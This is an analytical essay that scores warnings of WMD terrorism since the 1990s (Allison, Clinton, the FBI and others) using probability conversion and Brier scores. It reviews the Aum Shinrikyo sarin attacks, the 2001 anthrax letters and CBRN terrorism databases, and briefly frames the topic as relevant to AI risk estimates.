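# Warnings of imminent WMD terrorism since the 1990s: how they fared and what they imply for AI risk estimates

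## What counts as WMD terrorism and how a warning can be scored

WMD terrorism is the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by a non-state group or individual to kill on a mass scale. Since the end of the Cold War, officials, scholars and expert panels, most of them American, have repeatedly warned that such an attack was close. They could point to badly guarded nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, a Japanese cult's release of nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda's open interest in a nuclear bomb. The warnings multiplied after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By December 2026, no terrorist had set off a nuclear weapon, and no chemical or biological attack by terrorists had killed on the scale the warnings described.

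Either the forecasters misjudged the danger, or the danger was real and luck or prevention averted it. Which is closer to the truth also matters for AI, because some estimates of AI risk are built in a similar way. They start from what a model could help a person do, then infer how likely someone is to do it. But scoring the old warnings first requires deciding what would have made them correct, which is less obvious than it sounds.

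### CBRN weapons and mass destruction

A CBRN weapon is any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, however small its effect. WMD terrorism is a much narrower category, limited to attacks with a CBRN weapon that killed, or could readily have killed, on a mass scale. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, draw a roughly similar line. They say that only nuclear weapons always qualify as weapons of mass destruction, and that whether the other three qualify depends on the amount, nature and sophistication of the particular attack. Their definition also includes attacks that cause widespread social disruption or devastating economic loss, but a test based on deaths is easier to apply years later and fits what most of the warnings were about.

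As of 2018, Ackerman and Jacome knew of no unequivocal WMD attack by a non-state actor, although they cite a University of Maryland database with more than 517 cases since 1990 in which such actors pursued CBRN weapons or tried to use them.

The anthrax letters posted in the United States in autumn 2001 killed five people and sickened 17, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). They were a biological attack, but not mass destruction in the ordinary sense. Yet prosecutors were preparing to charge their suspect, who died before any indictment, with "Use of a Weapon of Mass Destruction". A tally of WMD attacks that uses the legal definition will therefore differ from one based on the number of deaths.

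The anthrax letters might or might not fulfil one earlier warning. In October 2000 Richard Clarke, a White House counter-terrorism official, said on television that President Clinton had put the chance of a chemical or biological attack on the United States within ten years at 100 percent. The political scientist John Mueller includes the remark in his list of warnings, *Terror predictions* (Mueller, 2012). A Reason magazine article about the list, *Remember When 2,000 to 5,000 Al Qaeda Operatives Had Supposedly Infiltrated America?*, first counted Clinton's forecast as a failure. After a reader pointed to the anthrax letters, the writer conceded the point in a footnote, explaining that he had taken Clinton to mean something larger.

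He may well have been right about what Clinton meant. But the word used was only "attack", and Clinton took office in 1993, so any ten-year window that opened during his presidency includes autumn 2001. The forecast of 100 percent therefore gets the best possible score if read literally and the worst possible if it meant a larger attack. It makes sense to score a warning on its literal wording and note when the speaker probably meant something bigger.

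### A sceptic's list

Mueller's compilation is the most convenient single collection of these statements, but it needs to be used with some care. Mueller is a political scientist at Ohio State University and a long-standing critic of what he sees as exaggerated fear of terrorism. The May 2012 version, which he labels a work in progress, has 69 entries from 1974 to 2011. Only about 17 name CBRN weapons. Most of the rest are about bombs, hijackings and attacks timed for elections. The others include threats from Osama bin Laden, official guesses at the number of al-Qaeda members living in American cities, and a talk-show joke about bin Laden's plans for Halloween.

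Several entries are second-hand. Clinton's forecast is reported by Clarke, and the best-known estimate by William Perry, a former secretary of defense, is taken from a newspaper column. The list also does not mark which warnings came true.

The larger problem is that striking statements get quoted and dull ones don't, so a collection of quotations will include too few people who thought the chance was small. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, reported that informed observers of the time put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city within ten years anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, so such people existed. Mueller does include one writer who suspected that al-Qaeda had already taken its best shot, but one entry is not enough to represent them. The list is good evidence that prominent people made the statements it quotes, but it can't be used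 to estimate what share of experts were wrong, because nobody knows how many forecasts it leaves out.

### What makes a warning scorable

In the broad sense, a warning is any public statement that an attack is likely or near, and many such warnings cannot be proven wrong. Walter Laqueur, a historian of terrorism, wrote in 1996 that most terrorist groups were unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future but that "some almost certainly will". Michael Scheuer, who had run the CIA's bin Laden unit, said in 2004 that an al-Qaeda attack of this kind in the United States was "pretty close to being inevitable". Neither gave a date, so no number of years without an attack can prove them wrong. Other statements that people remember as predictions were claims about the present. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told the Senate in February 2003 that bin Laden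 had a sophisticated biological weapons capability. That claim could be right or wrong, but it did not predict an attack.

A forecast, in the strict sense, names an event, a deadline and a probability or a phrase that stands for one. Perry's warning qualifies because it gave, as reported in August 2004, an even chance of a nuclear terrorist strike within six years. "More likely than not" also qualifies as a probability, since it means anything above 50 percent. "High probability" is harder to score because one speaker might mean 60 percent and another 95, so the result depends partly on the scorer's guess about what the speaker meant.

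A numerical forecast can also be vague. At a conference in early 2005, the journalist Steve Coll asked a group of about 60 nuclear weapons scientists and terrorism specialists who among them thought the chance of a nuclear explosion on US soil over the next several decades was below 5 percent. Three or four raised a hand. The rest implicitly put the chance at 5 percent or more, but they gave no exact probability, and "the next several decades" sets no exact deadline.

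Scoring a warning also depends on what event it predicts. John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the United Nations, wrote to a Security Council committee in April 2003 that there was a high probability that al-Qaeda would "attempt" an attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years. In February 2009, just after leaving office as vice president, Dick Cheney also spoke of a high probability of an attempt, and said that its success would depend on whether the new administration kept his policies. A forecast of an attempt is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast of an attack. Plots can collapse early or stay secret, so the absence of a known attempt is weak evidence that there was none. A lenient scorer can also count almost any amateur with a recipe as an attempt, and the database of 517 cases would supply many candidates.

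The conditions attached to a warning cause the most argument. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in April 1995 that "in the absence of a determined program of action" Americans should expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade was out. In his 2004 book, he judged a nuclear attack on America in the following ten years more likely than not "on the current path". If no attack happens, a forecaster can always reply that the world left that path, and sometimes this will be true. But unless the forecaster said beforehand how much action would be enough, nobody can check, and the forecast is about as hard to prove wrong as one without a date.

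Allison avoided this problem by betting. His later article *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison 2018) describes bets he made with more sceptical colleagues, $51 of his money against $49 of theirs, that an act of nuclear terrorism would take place before 31 December 2014. The bets, as he describes them, were unconditional. He lost them and was glad to lose.

### Putting forecasts on one scale

Forecasters choose different periods, and the headline number misleads unless somebody converts it. Suppose the chance of an attack is the same every year; call it r. The chance of getting through one year without an attack is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)^n. If P is the chance of at least one attack in the whole period, then

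P = 1 − (1 − r)^n, and so r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

An even chance over ten years comes to about 6.7 percent a year. Dividing 50 by 10 gives 5 percent, which is too low, because a 5 percent chance each year gives only about 40 percent over the decade. Perry's even chance was for six years, which comes to about 10.9 percent a year, well above the yearly risk implied by the same odds over a decade.

A yearly probability can imply a surprisingly high probability over a decade. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that he put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city at perhaps 20 percent a year, though he said it could be 10. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis calculated in an Arms Control Wonk blog post, *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), that 20 percent a year compounds to nearly 90 percent over ten years and 99 percent over twenty. Lewis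 thought the true figure was about ten times lower, or 2 percent a year, which still comes to 18 percent over a decade.

The formula assumes that the chance of an attack is the same every year, which is unrealistic because terrorist groups rise and collapse and governments tighten security. The yearly rate is best treated as an average that makes forecasts comparable. It doesn't show whether the forecaster expected the danger to come early or late.

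### The Brier score

Once the deadline for a probability forecast has passed, the Brier score measures how far off the forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by misstating their beliefs. His original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score of the version commonly used today.

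The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose an analyst privately thinks the chance of an attack is 10 percent. If she says 10 percent, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, where lower is better. If she says 50 percent to get the government's attention, it is 0.25. If she says zero to look level-headed, it is 0.10. Whatever her private belief is, she gets the best expected score by reporting it.

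Here is how a range of ten-year forecasts of nuclear terrorism would score. The 29 percent comes from a worked example by Bunn, who offered its assumptions as one plausible set. He noted that the result happened to equal the average answer in a 2005 survey of experts.

| Forecast | Chance over ten years | Yearly rate | Score if nothing happens | Score if an attack happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin's 20% a year, from Arms Control Wonk | 89% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
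| Even chance in ten years | 50% | 6.7% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worked example in Bunn | 29% | 3.4% | 0.084 | 0.50 |
| Lewis's "ten times lower", from Arms Control Wonk | 18% | 2% | 0.033 | 0.67 |
| Lowest estimate cited by Bunn | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

The last two columns are best read together. A forecaster who said 1 percent looks very accurate after a decade without an attack, but a single attack would have made the same person look reckless. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, notes that analysts normally average the score over many forecasts for this reason. Researchers on nuclear terrorism get a new test only every decade or so, whereas weather forecasters get one every day.

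The Brier score has a further weakness when the event is rare. Someone who always says "never" gets a perfect score until an attack happens, and needs no insight to do it. The score is useful for distinguishing a forecast of 50 percent from one of 5 percent, but close to useless for distinguishing 5 percent from 1 percent. After a decade without an attack, a 5 percent forecast scores 0.0025 and a 1 percent forecast scores 0.0001, although one forecaster thought the danger five times greater than the other did.

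### One miss and many

A forecast that gives an event an even chance is not refuted when the event doesn't happen. Allison compares such a forecast to a coin weighted to land heads 51 percent of the time. One toss that comes up tails shows very little, since that should happen 49 times in 100. He later put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, and again no attack occurred. By his arithmetic, two decades without an attack are still unremarkable, with a chance of about one in four. The chance would fall below 3 percent only after five such decades, which is roughly what he means when he says that disproving his estimate statistically would take a lifetime.

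The arithmetic is right, but it shows only whether the record rules out 51 percent, not which forecaster's estimate the record favours. A quiet decade had a probability of 0.5 if the true chance of an attack in a decade was 50 percent, and 0.99 if it was 1 percent. One quiet decade therefore roughly doubles the odds in favour of the low forecaster, and two raise them nearly fourfold. Someone who began by thinking the high estimate ten times more credible than the low one should still prefer it after both decades, though by much less.

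Many misses by many people ought to count for more than a single miss. If five independent forecasts each had an even chance of coming true, all five would fail only one time in 32, and all of ten such forecasts would fail about one time in a thousand. After enough misses, a fault in how the forecasters arrived at their numbers is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

Warnings count as separate tests only if they are independent. If ten experts all say in 2004 that a nuclear attack within ten years is an even bet, and no attack occurs, their forecasts together provide only one test. Forecasts for different decades or different weapons are closer to separate tests. Even these share causes, since the same campaign against al-Qaeda that made a nuclear plot less likely also made a biological one less likely. The record since the 1990s therefore contains far fewer separate tests than warnings.

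## Chemical and biological attacks by non-state actors since 1990

Between 1990 and 2024, terrorists carried out or attempted nearly 300 attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, most of which killed nobody. The 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the 2001 anthrax letters became the standard examples for both sides of the argument over the warnings.

### Aum Shinrikyo

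Aum Shinrikyo, or "Supreme Truth", grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. After a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, he decided the cult should bring about the apocalypse.

Few terrorist groups have had as many resources as Aum Shinrikyo. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, the cult had more than 10,000 followers in Japan at its peak and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, and Asahara's closest aides included scientists and doctors from Japan's top universities. Terrorism analyst Peter Bergen says in CTC Sentinel (2026) that followers' donations gave the cult access to hundreds of millions of dollars.

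The cult tried biological weapons first, and nobody fell ill. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its programme the most extensive non-state biological weapons effort discovered so far. It concentrated on botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1990 members released what they hoped was the toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, and the authorities didn't notice. In 1993 they released what they hoped was anthrax from one of their own buildings in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

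Cult members who accidentally exposed themselves were not harmed either. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. He also doubts that a dangerous strain would have been enough, because the cult did badly at every later stage too. Asahara's own theory was that the Americans were exaggerating bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time on it.

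The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 27 June 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential area of Matsumoto. The Japan Times (2020) reports that the intended targets were judges about to rule on a case over land the cult had bought. Eight people died. The number of injured depends on the definition. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives 140, a figure from trial records. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) gives about 600 people with some degree of poisoning, 58 of whom were admitted to hospital. It lists seven deaths, the total at the time.

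On the morning of 20 March 1995, five members released sarin in five train cars on three subway lines that pass through Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's government district. The attack killed 14 people, though some sources give 12 or 13. According to The Japan Times, 13 victims had died by the end of 1996, and a fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died on 10 March 2020 after years bedridden with severe brain damage. The figure of 12 is an older count that still appears in, for example, The Japan Times' *Aum's Hayashi loses final appeal* (2008) and Ackerman and Jacome.

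Counts of the injured vary much more. Ackerman and Jacome put the number at more than 1,000, the Public Security Intelligence Agency at more than 5,800, and ABC News at more than 6,000. The agency's figure counts victims who received benefit payments under a relief law. The higher figures include many people who were only mildly affected, so they are a better measure of how many people the attack reached than of how close it came to killing them.

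Police raided the cult's headquarters two days later. In May, members still free tried and failed to release cyanide gas at Shinjuku station. By ABC News' count, Aum killed 27 people, including those it murdered by conventional means. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

### The anthrax letters and the ricin arrests

Anthrax letters addressed to journalists and members of Congress arrived within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and killed five people. They contained phrases such as "Death to America" and at first looked like the work of Islamist terrorists. Bergen argues that the letters strongly shaped President Bush's view of the threat, because they seemed to show that terrorists were already using weapons of mass destruction in the United States.

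The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US government biodefence laboratory, and that he had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, so no court ever tested the case, and there is some reason to doubt it. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the Justice Department later cleared. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. This makes the laboratory evidence weaker than the FBI had suggested, but it doesn't clear Ivins, because the FBI also relied on other evidence.

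If the FBI was right, a specialist with years of training and legitimate access to the organism carried out the deadliest biological attack of the period, so the attack gives little indication of what an outside group could do. It also killed far fewer people than attacks that needed no special skill. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. On New Year's Day 2025, an Islamic State supporter killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck, the same number as the Tokyo attack killed.

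Since 2001, militants interested in biological weapons have mostly turned to ricin, a plant toxin that cannot spread from person to person. Bergen describes three cases. Kamel Bourgass, a militant with links to al-Qaeda, tried to make it in Britain in 2003, and a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State tried in Cologne in 2018. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch who was carrying material suitable for making ricin. None of the three used it.

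### What the databases count

The most useful public count of these incidents comes from POICN, the University of Maryland database that Ackerman and Jacome cited. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman 2019) introduced it to other researchers, and *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025) describes its successor, which has 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Only 284 of these were attacks or attempted attacks, and many were plots that police broke up or the plotters abandoned.

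Of the 284 attacks, 83.5 percent involved chemicals and about 10 percent involved biological agents. Every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin rather than a living organism. At least 43 percent of all the attacks took place during an insurgency, and three groups were behind the main peaks: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017.

Binder identifies 65 attacks, out of 284, in which the agent itself killed someone. He gives the share as 31.3 percent, but it is actually 23 percent, or 25 percent if the 28 attacks with no reliable death toll are left out.

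The Global Terrorism Database goes back further, to 1970, and covers terrorism of every kind. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) found 390 CBRN attacks in it up to 2018, less than 0.3 percent of all terrorist attacks. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) used the same database to calculate the toll of terrorist attacks in general.

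| Type of attack | Period | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 1990–2024 | 284 | 546 | 1.9 | Binder |
| CBRN | 1970–2018 | 390 | 930 | 2.4 | Tin and colleagues |
| Chemical only | 1970–2018 | 347 | 921 | 2.7 | Tin and colleagues |
| Biological only | 1970–2018 | 31 | 9 | 0.3 | Tin and colleagues |
| Radiological only | 1970–2018 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Tin and colleagues |
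| All terrorism | 1970–2019 | 168,003 | 339,435 | 2.1 | Tin and colleagues |

The average CBRN attack has killed about as many people as the average terrorist attack of any kind, most of which involve explosives or guns. Even this average may overstate how deadly CBRN attacks usually are, because it includes a mass murder connected with a Ugandan cult in 2000. Tin, Pepper and colleagues list it as the deadliest single chemical attack, with 200 deaths. Without it, the average for CBRN attacks in the Global Terrorism Database falls from 2.4 deaths to 1.9.

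The 347 chemical attacks did, however, injure an average of about 39 people each, compared with about three for terrorist attacks in general. Without the Tokyo attack, the average is still about 23.

These averages are a poor test of the warnings. Few of them predicted that the typical CBRN attack would be deadly, only that one would be enormous, so the few largest attacks matter most. Besides Tokyo and the Ugandan killings, Ackerman and Jacome mention a 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia that caused hundreds of casualties, but they see doubt about either the perpetrators' intentions or the numbers in all their closest cases. None of these attacks killed nearly as many people as those of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 without any CBRN weapon.

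The databases also have gaps. Binder's team used only public sources, so a plot that a government kept secret would be missing. The main count also leaves out poisonings with a purely criminal motive, some of which were deadlier than most of the terrorist attacks. In a separate database of perpetrators that goes back to 1932, Binder found 12 individuals whose plots each killed at least five people, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. These cases suggest that killing several people with chemicals doesn't take great expertise, despite the low toll from terrorism, but they don't show that the same is true of killing thousands.

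W. Seth Carus's older catalogue of the illicit use of biological agents since 1900 is often cited alongside these databases, but it stops before the anthrax letters and so covers little of the period for which most of the warnings predicted attacks.

No terrorist has caused a nuclear explosion. Nuclear cases make up 3 percent of the CBRN events in Binder's data, and all of them are attempts to acquire material. The number of CBRN events has declined slowly and unevenly since about 2000, and no year after 2017 had more than ten. All the attacks recorded from 2021 to 2024 took place in Ukraine and Russia. Bergen's history, published in September 2026, adds the Gujarat arrest but no mass killing, and none was known as of December 2026.

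### Two readings of Aum

Bale and Ackerman's *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats* recounts that after the Tokyo attack, many experts thought Aum had broken a taboo and other groups would soon follow. Others expected terrorists to stay with the conventional weapons they knew. Writing some years later, Bale and Ackerman thought neither side had been entirely right, since there had been no significant spike in attacks but the authorities had interrupted several apparent plots. The data since then favour those who expected little imitation. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State used chemical weapons repeatedly, but mostly crude ones in war zones, and nobody has carried out another attack like the one in Tokyo.

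It is less clear how close Aum came to killing thousands. Bergen is sceptical that it came close, because the cult had money, trained scientists and a crowded, enclosed target, yet by his count killed only 13 people. If a group with those advantages could not cause mass death, poorer groups with fewer scientists should find it even harder.

The case for worry begins with how little attention the cult attracted. It released biological agents around Tokyo for years without any consequences, and it killed eight people in Matsumoto nine months before it attacked the subway. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the victims, told ABC News that the subway attack "could have been prevented" if the police had connected the cult to its earlier crimes. An accident the previous summer had also put the cult's main sarin plant out of action by the time of the attack. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary,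 led a study, published by the think tank CNAS, that was based on interviews with members of the cult, some of them on death row. He compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless "but some chambers are loaded" (CNAS 2011).

Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, sees reasons for both comfort and concern. He thinks the cult's biological efforts failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might be more competent. The cult also kept trying after each failure, but it was easily frightened. When police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, it assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them.

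The sceptical reading seems stronger for biological weapons and the worried one for chemical weapons. Aum's biological programme had so many separate problems that fixing any one of them would probably not have produced a mass killing. With sarin, the cult had already killed people twice and could reach thousands of commuters in one morning. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig's study also found chemical weapons to be the more viable option for terrorists.

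Even the reassurance about biology rests on very few cases. When Bleek wrote, Aum's programme and the anthrax letters were the only two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons. If half of all such efforts caused mass death, there would still be a one-in-four chance that neither of these two did.

The Tokyo attack is also the only one since 1990 that can plausibly be counted as WMD terrorism, because it could easily have killed on a mass scale. If it is counted, there was one such attack in March 1995 and there have been none in the 31 years since. That would count in favor of anyone who had predicted it, but most of the well-known warnings came afterwards.

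## The warnings of the 1990s

Fear that terrorists would turn to weapons of mass destruction goes back at least to the early 1970s. *Terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction* (O'Neil, 2003) gives three reasons why this fear grew so much after the Cold War. The Soviet Union collapsed and left its weapons and materials poorly guarded. A more lethal kind of terrorist group seemed to be emerging. Americans also learned that terrorists could strike them at home, first at the World Trade Center in 1993 and again in Oklahoma City in April 1995, where a bomb killed 168 people. The Tokyo subway attack came a month before the Oklahoma City bombing.

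The evidence about Soviet material was worrying but hard to interpret. Schmid (1999), in *Terrorism and the use of weapons of mass destruction*, reports that nuclear smuggling cases in Germany rose from 41 in 1991 to 267 in 1994. But 85 of the 1994 cases were frauds, and the number of cases in which authorities seized material hardly changed, at 18 in 1992, 21 in 1993 and 19 in 1994. Cases fell in 1995, which Schmid thought could mean either that controls had improved or that smugglers had become more skilled.

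### The "new terrorism"

In 1975 the terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins wrote that terrorists want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". The idea was that a group with political aims needs supporters and sponsors, and a massacre would drive both away. The "new terrorism" thesis held that this restraint did not bind religious and apocalyptic groups, which wanted mass death for its own sake. Matthew Morgan, an army captain who wrote about the thesis in 2004, quotes the former CIA director James Woolsey as saying that terrorists no longer wanted a seat at the table but wanted "to destroy the table and everyone sitting at it". Ashton Carter, a former Pentagon official, made the same distinction in Harvard Magazine's *Understanding Terrorism* (2002), saying that the motive for mass terror was, at least in some important cases, "vengeful or messianic" rather than political.

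The thesis mattered because it gave people a reason to set the past record aside. An op-ed in the Los Angeles Times (1997) conceded that chemical and biological agents had been around for nearly a century and that terrorists had rarely used them, but argued that a new type of terrorist had appeared. If that was right, decades of restraint by older groups were weak evidence of what would come next.

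The warnings were right that a religious group might want to kill thousands, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed, but a group can kill that many people without WMD. Schmid lists 12 attacks between 1979 and 1998 that each killed more than 100 people, and all of them used bombs, fire or other conventional means. Eight of the 12 happened before 1990, which gives some support to analysts who argued, against Morgan's side of the debate, that mass-casualty bombing was not new.

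### Allison's forecast

Graham Allison made the clearest forecast of the 1990s in *Must We Wait for the Nuclear Morning After?* (Allison 1995), published in the Washington Post eleven days after the Oklahoma City bombing. He predicted nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade was out unless there was "a determined program of action". He argued that only technical capacity, not conscience, had limited the bombers in Oklahoma City and New York, and that this limit was loosening every month as Russia lost control of more than 30,000 nuclear weapons and the material for 100,000 more. He did not estimate how many groups were trying to get a bomb or how often such efforts failed.

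No such attack took place. The closest anyone came to nuclear terrorism anywhere in those years was in November 1995, when Chechens reportedly left a small container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park as a threat. This was not a nuclear bomb or an attack on Americans.

It seems fair to count Allison's forecast as a miss, even though it applied only if there was no determined programme to secure Russia's nuclear material. He defined such a programme as a joint American and Russian effort, starting that summer, to secure more than 1,000 tons of material and buy up Russia's surplus, at a cost of perhaps $30 billion. He thought this possible but not likely, so he evidently expected his condition to be met. The United States did pay for some of this work, but the two governments fell well short of what Allison had asked for. In 1999 Schmid saw no clear signs that security at the Soviet sites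 had improved significantly in the previous few years, and in 2003 O'Neil still called Russia's arrangements woefully underdeveloped.

How wrong the warning was depends on what probability "every reason to anticipate" meant. The Brier score is 0.25 if it meant an even chance and 0.64 if it meant 80 percent. Even the lower probability implies a risk of about 14 percent a year, because the deadline was less than five years away.

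### Warnings without a date

Walter Laqueur's *Postmodern Terrorism* (1996) is more cautious than the line people quote from it. Laqueur spends several paragraphs explaining why most groups would not use weapons of mass destruction. The weapons were hard to make and handle, using them would invite severe retaliation, a mass poisoning would bring terrible publicity, and guns and bombs were usually enough. He expected the exceptions to be apocalyptic sects, groups driven to despair, and individuals or tiny cells that nobody was watching.

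Laqueur predicted, without giving a date, that some groups "almost certainly will" use such weapons. That came true if he meant any use at all, since al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State both used chemicals, but it has not come true in 30 years if he meant mass killing. His ranking of the weapons is easier to check. He put chemical weapons first, nuclear second and biological last. He was right about chemical weapons, but biological weapons should have ranked above nuclear.

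The best-known work of 1998, *Catastrophic Terrorism* (Carter, Deutch and Zelikow, 1998), warned that terrorists "may gain access" to weapons of mass destruction but made no forecast. In the abstract, Carter and his co-authors wrote that the danger loomed larger than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. That is a strong claim about how worried to be, but it gives no date or probability. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that they dramatised the threat and seemed to be helping to launch a campaign.

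*America's Achilles' Heel*, a 1998 book by Richard Falkenrath, Robert Newman and Bradley Thayer, also warned of WMD terrorism. It argued that optimists relied on bad assumptions about whether terrorists could get these weapons and would use them, but it did not predict an attack by a particular year. O'Neil cites Falkenrath's work from the same year for the less alarming view that causing mass casualties with a biological weapon was still beyond most terrorist groups.

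### Clinton's forecast

President Clinton's forecast tended to get stronger as other people repeated it. The earliest version is in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999). On 21 January 1999, Clinton told the New York Times reporters that Americans "probably shouldn't be too worried" about the very near term, but that he thought it "highly likely" that some group would attempt "either the use or the threat of a chemical or biological operation" within "the next few years". At a White House (1999) briefing the next day, Richard Clarke said the government knew of no imminent attack, but that such attacks were "growing increasingly likely".

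Within about a week, Democracy Now!'s *Clinton's Anti-Terrorism Proposal* reported Clinton as warning that a group "will launch" an attack on the continental United States. Schmid kept the words about a threat but changed "the next few years" to five years. By October, OODA Loop (1999) reported simply that the president expected an attack on an American city within five years. Clarke gave the "100 percent" version on television a year later.

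Clarke may have been recalling a private conversation in which Clinton was blunter. But in December 1999, Clinton was still speaking publicly of an attempt. Asked about the next 10 or 20 years in the White House's *Interview of the President by Charlie Rose of 60 Minutes II* (1999), he said it was "highly likely that someone will try".

Clinton's warning of January 1999 was almost certain to come true because a threat alone would fulfill it, and he himself mentioned more than a dozen false alarms over anthrax in California in the previous month. The anthrax letters fulfilled the harder part, actual use, in under three years, but they differed from what he had described. His example was a biological attack on a crowd of 10,000 in Washington, and he worried about foreign groups such as bin Laden's, whereas the FBI's suspect in the letters was an American scientist.

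Clinton said he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if critics could say 20 years later that he had been "a kook" and that nothing had happened. By January 2019, it was not quite true that nothing had happened, but there had been no catastrophic WMD attack.

The FBI made a similar forecast in 1998. It told the Senate that "continued instances of WMD use" in the United States were very likely in the next two to five years, according to *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11* (Stover, 2011). The word "continued" shows that the FBI was already counting small incidents. The table shows scores for the four forecasts with usable deadlines, counting "every reason to anticipate" as 80 percent and "highly likely" or "very likely" as 90 percent. Those percentages are guesses, but other reasonable ones would not change the pattern.

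| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Score on the wording | Score if it meant mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 1995 | Nuclear terrorism against American targets | End of 1999 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| FBI, 1998, from Stover | WMD use in the United States | Early 2003 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Clinton, 1999, from Public Papers of the Presidents | Attempted use or threat of a chemical or biological attack | "Next few years", taken as five | 0.01 | 0.81 |
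| Clinton according to Clarke, from Mueller | Chemical or biological attack in the United States | Ten years | 0 | 1 |

The three good scores amount to roughly one success, because they depend almost entirely on the same few envelopes. They are also weak evidence of skill, since two of the three forecasts covered events that were already happening.

A 1985 poll of readers of the journal TVI Report, mostly officials and researchers, produced a less famous but more accurate forecast. Stover reports that 69 percent thought terrorists would probably use chemical weapons by the end of the century, while the prevailing view was that biological or nuclear use was unlikely. Aum then used sarin twice. Its biological releases harmed nobody, and no terrorist used a nuclear weapon.

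### Did the fear of WMD crowd out other threats?

After September 2001, some specialists argued that worry about WMD had distracted people from the attack that was coming. Andrew Silke, who studies terrorism research, wrote that an "obsession" with WMD would probably be judged the field's second-worst failing, after its neglect of al-Qaeda. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman told Congress that American planning for mass-casualty attacks had implicitly assumed that terrorists would use germs or chemicals.

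Stover, an air force major, tested the charge in a master's thesis using unclassified sources. He expected to confirm it but rejected it. Silke found nearly six times as much research on CBRN tactics as on suicide tactics, but that ratio mainly reflects how little anyone wrote about suicide attacks. By Silke's own count, CBRN terrorism made up only 2.7 percent of research before the attacks. Stover's broader keyword search found the subject in just under 10 percent of articles in each of the two main terrorism journals.

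Stover's other evidence is less comforting than he makes it sound. Of the 295 works in a 1998 Library of Congress bibliography on future trends in terrorism, 209 (71 percent) dealt with CBRN weapons. Stover lowers this to about 34 percent by excluding press articles and a batch of replies to one author, but he excludes them only from the CBRN works and not from the total. Excluding them from both gives about 54 percent. A bibliography about the future will lean towards threats that haven't happened yet, so even this share doesn't prove obsession. But Stover's standard for obsession is also very high. He says the vast majority of articles in an obsessed field would be about CBRN terrorism, but a subject can crowd out others long before it reaches that share.

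The budget doesn't suggest that WMD dominated counterterrorism either. In January 1999 Clinton asked Congress for $10 billion to deal with terrorism, according to the USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1999). Nearly $1.4 billion of it was for defence against chemical and biological attacks. That was more than double the amount two years earlier, but only about a seventh of the total.

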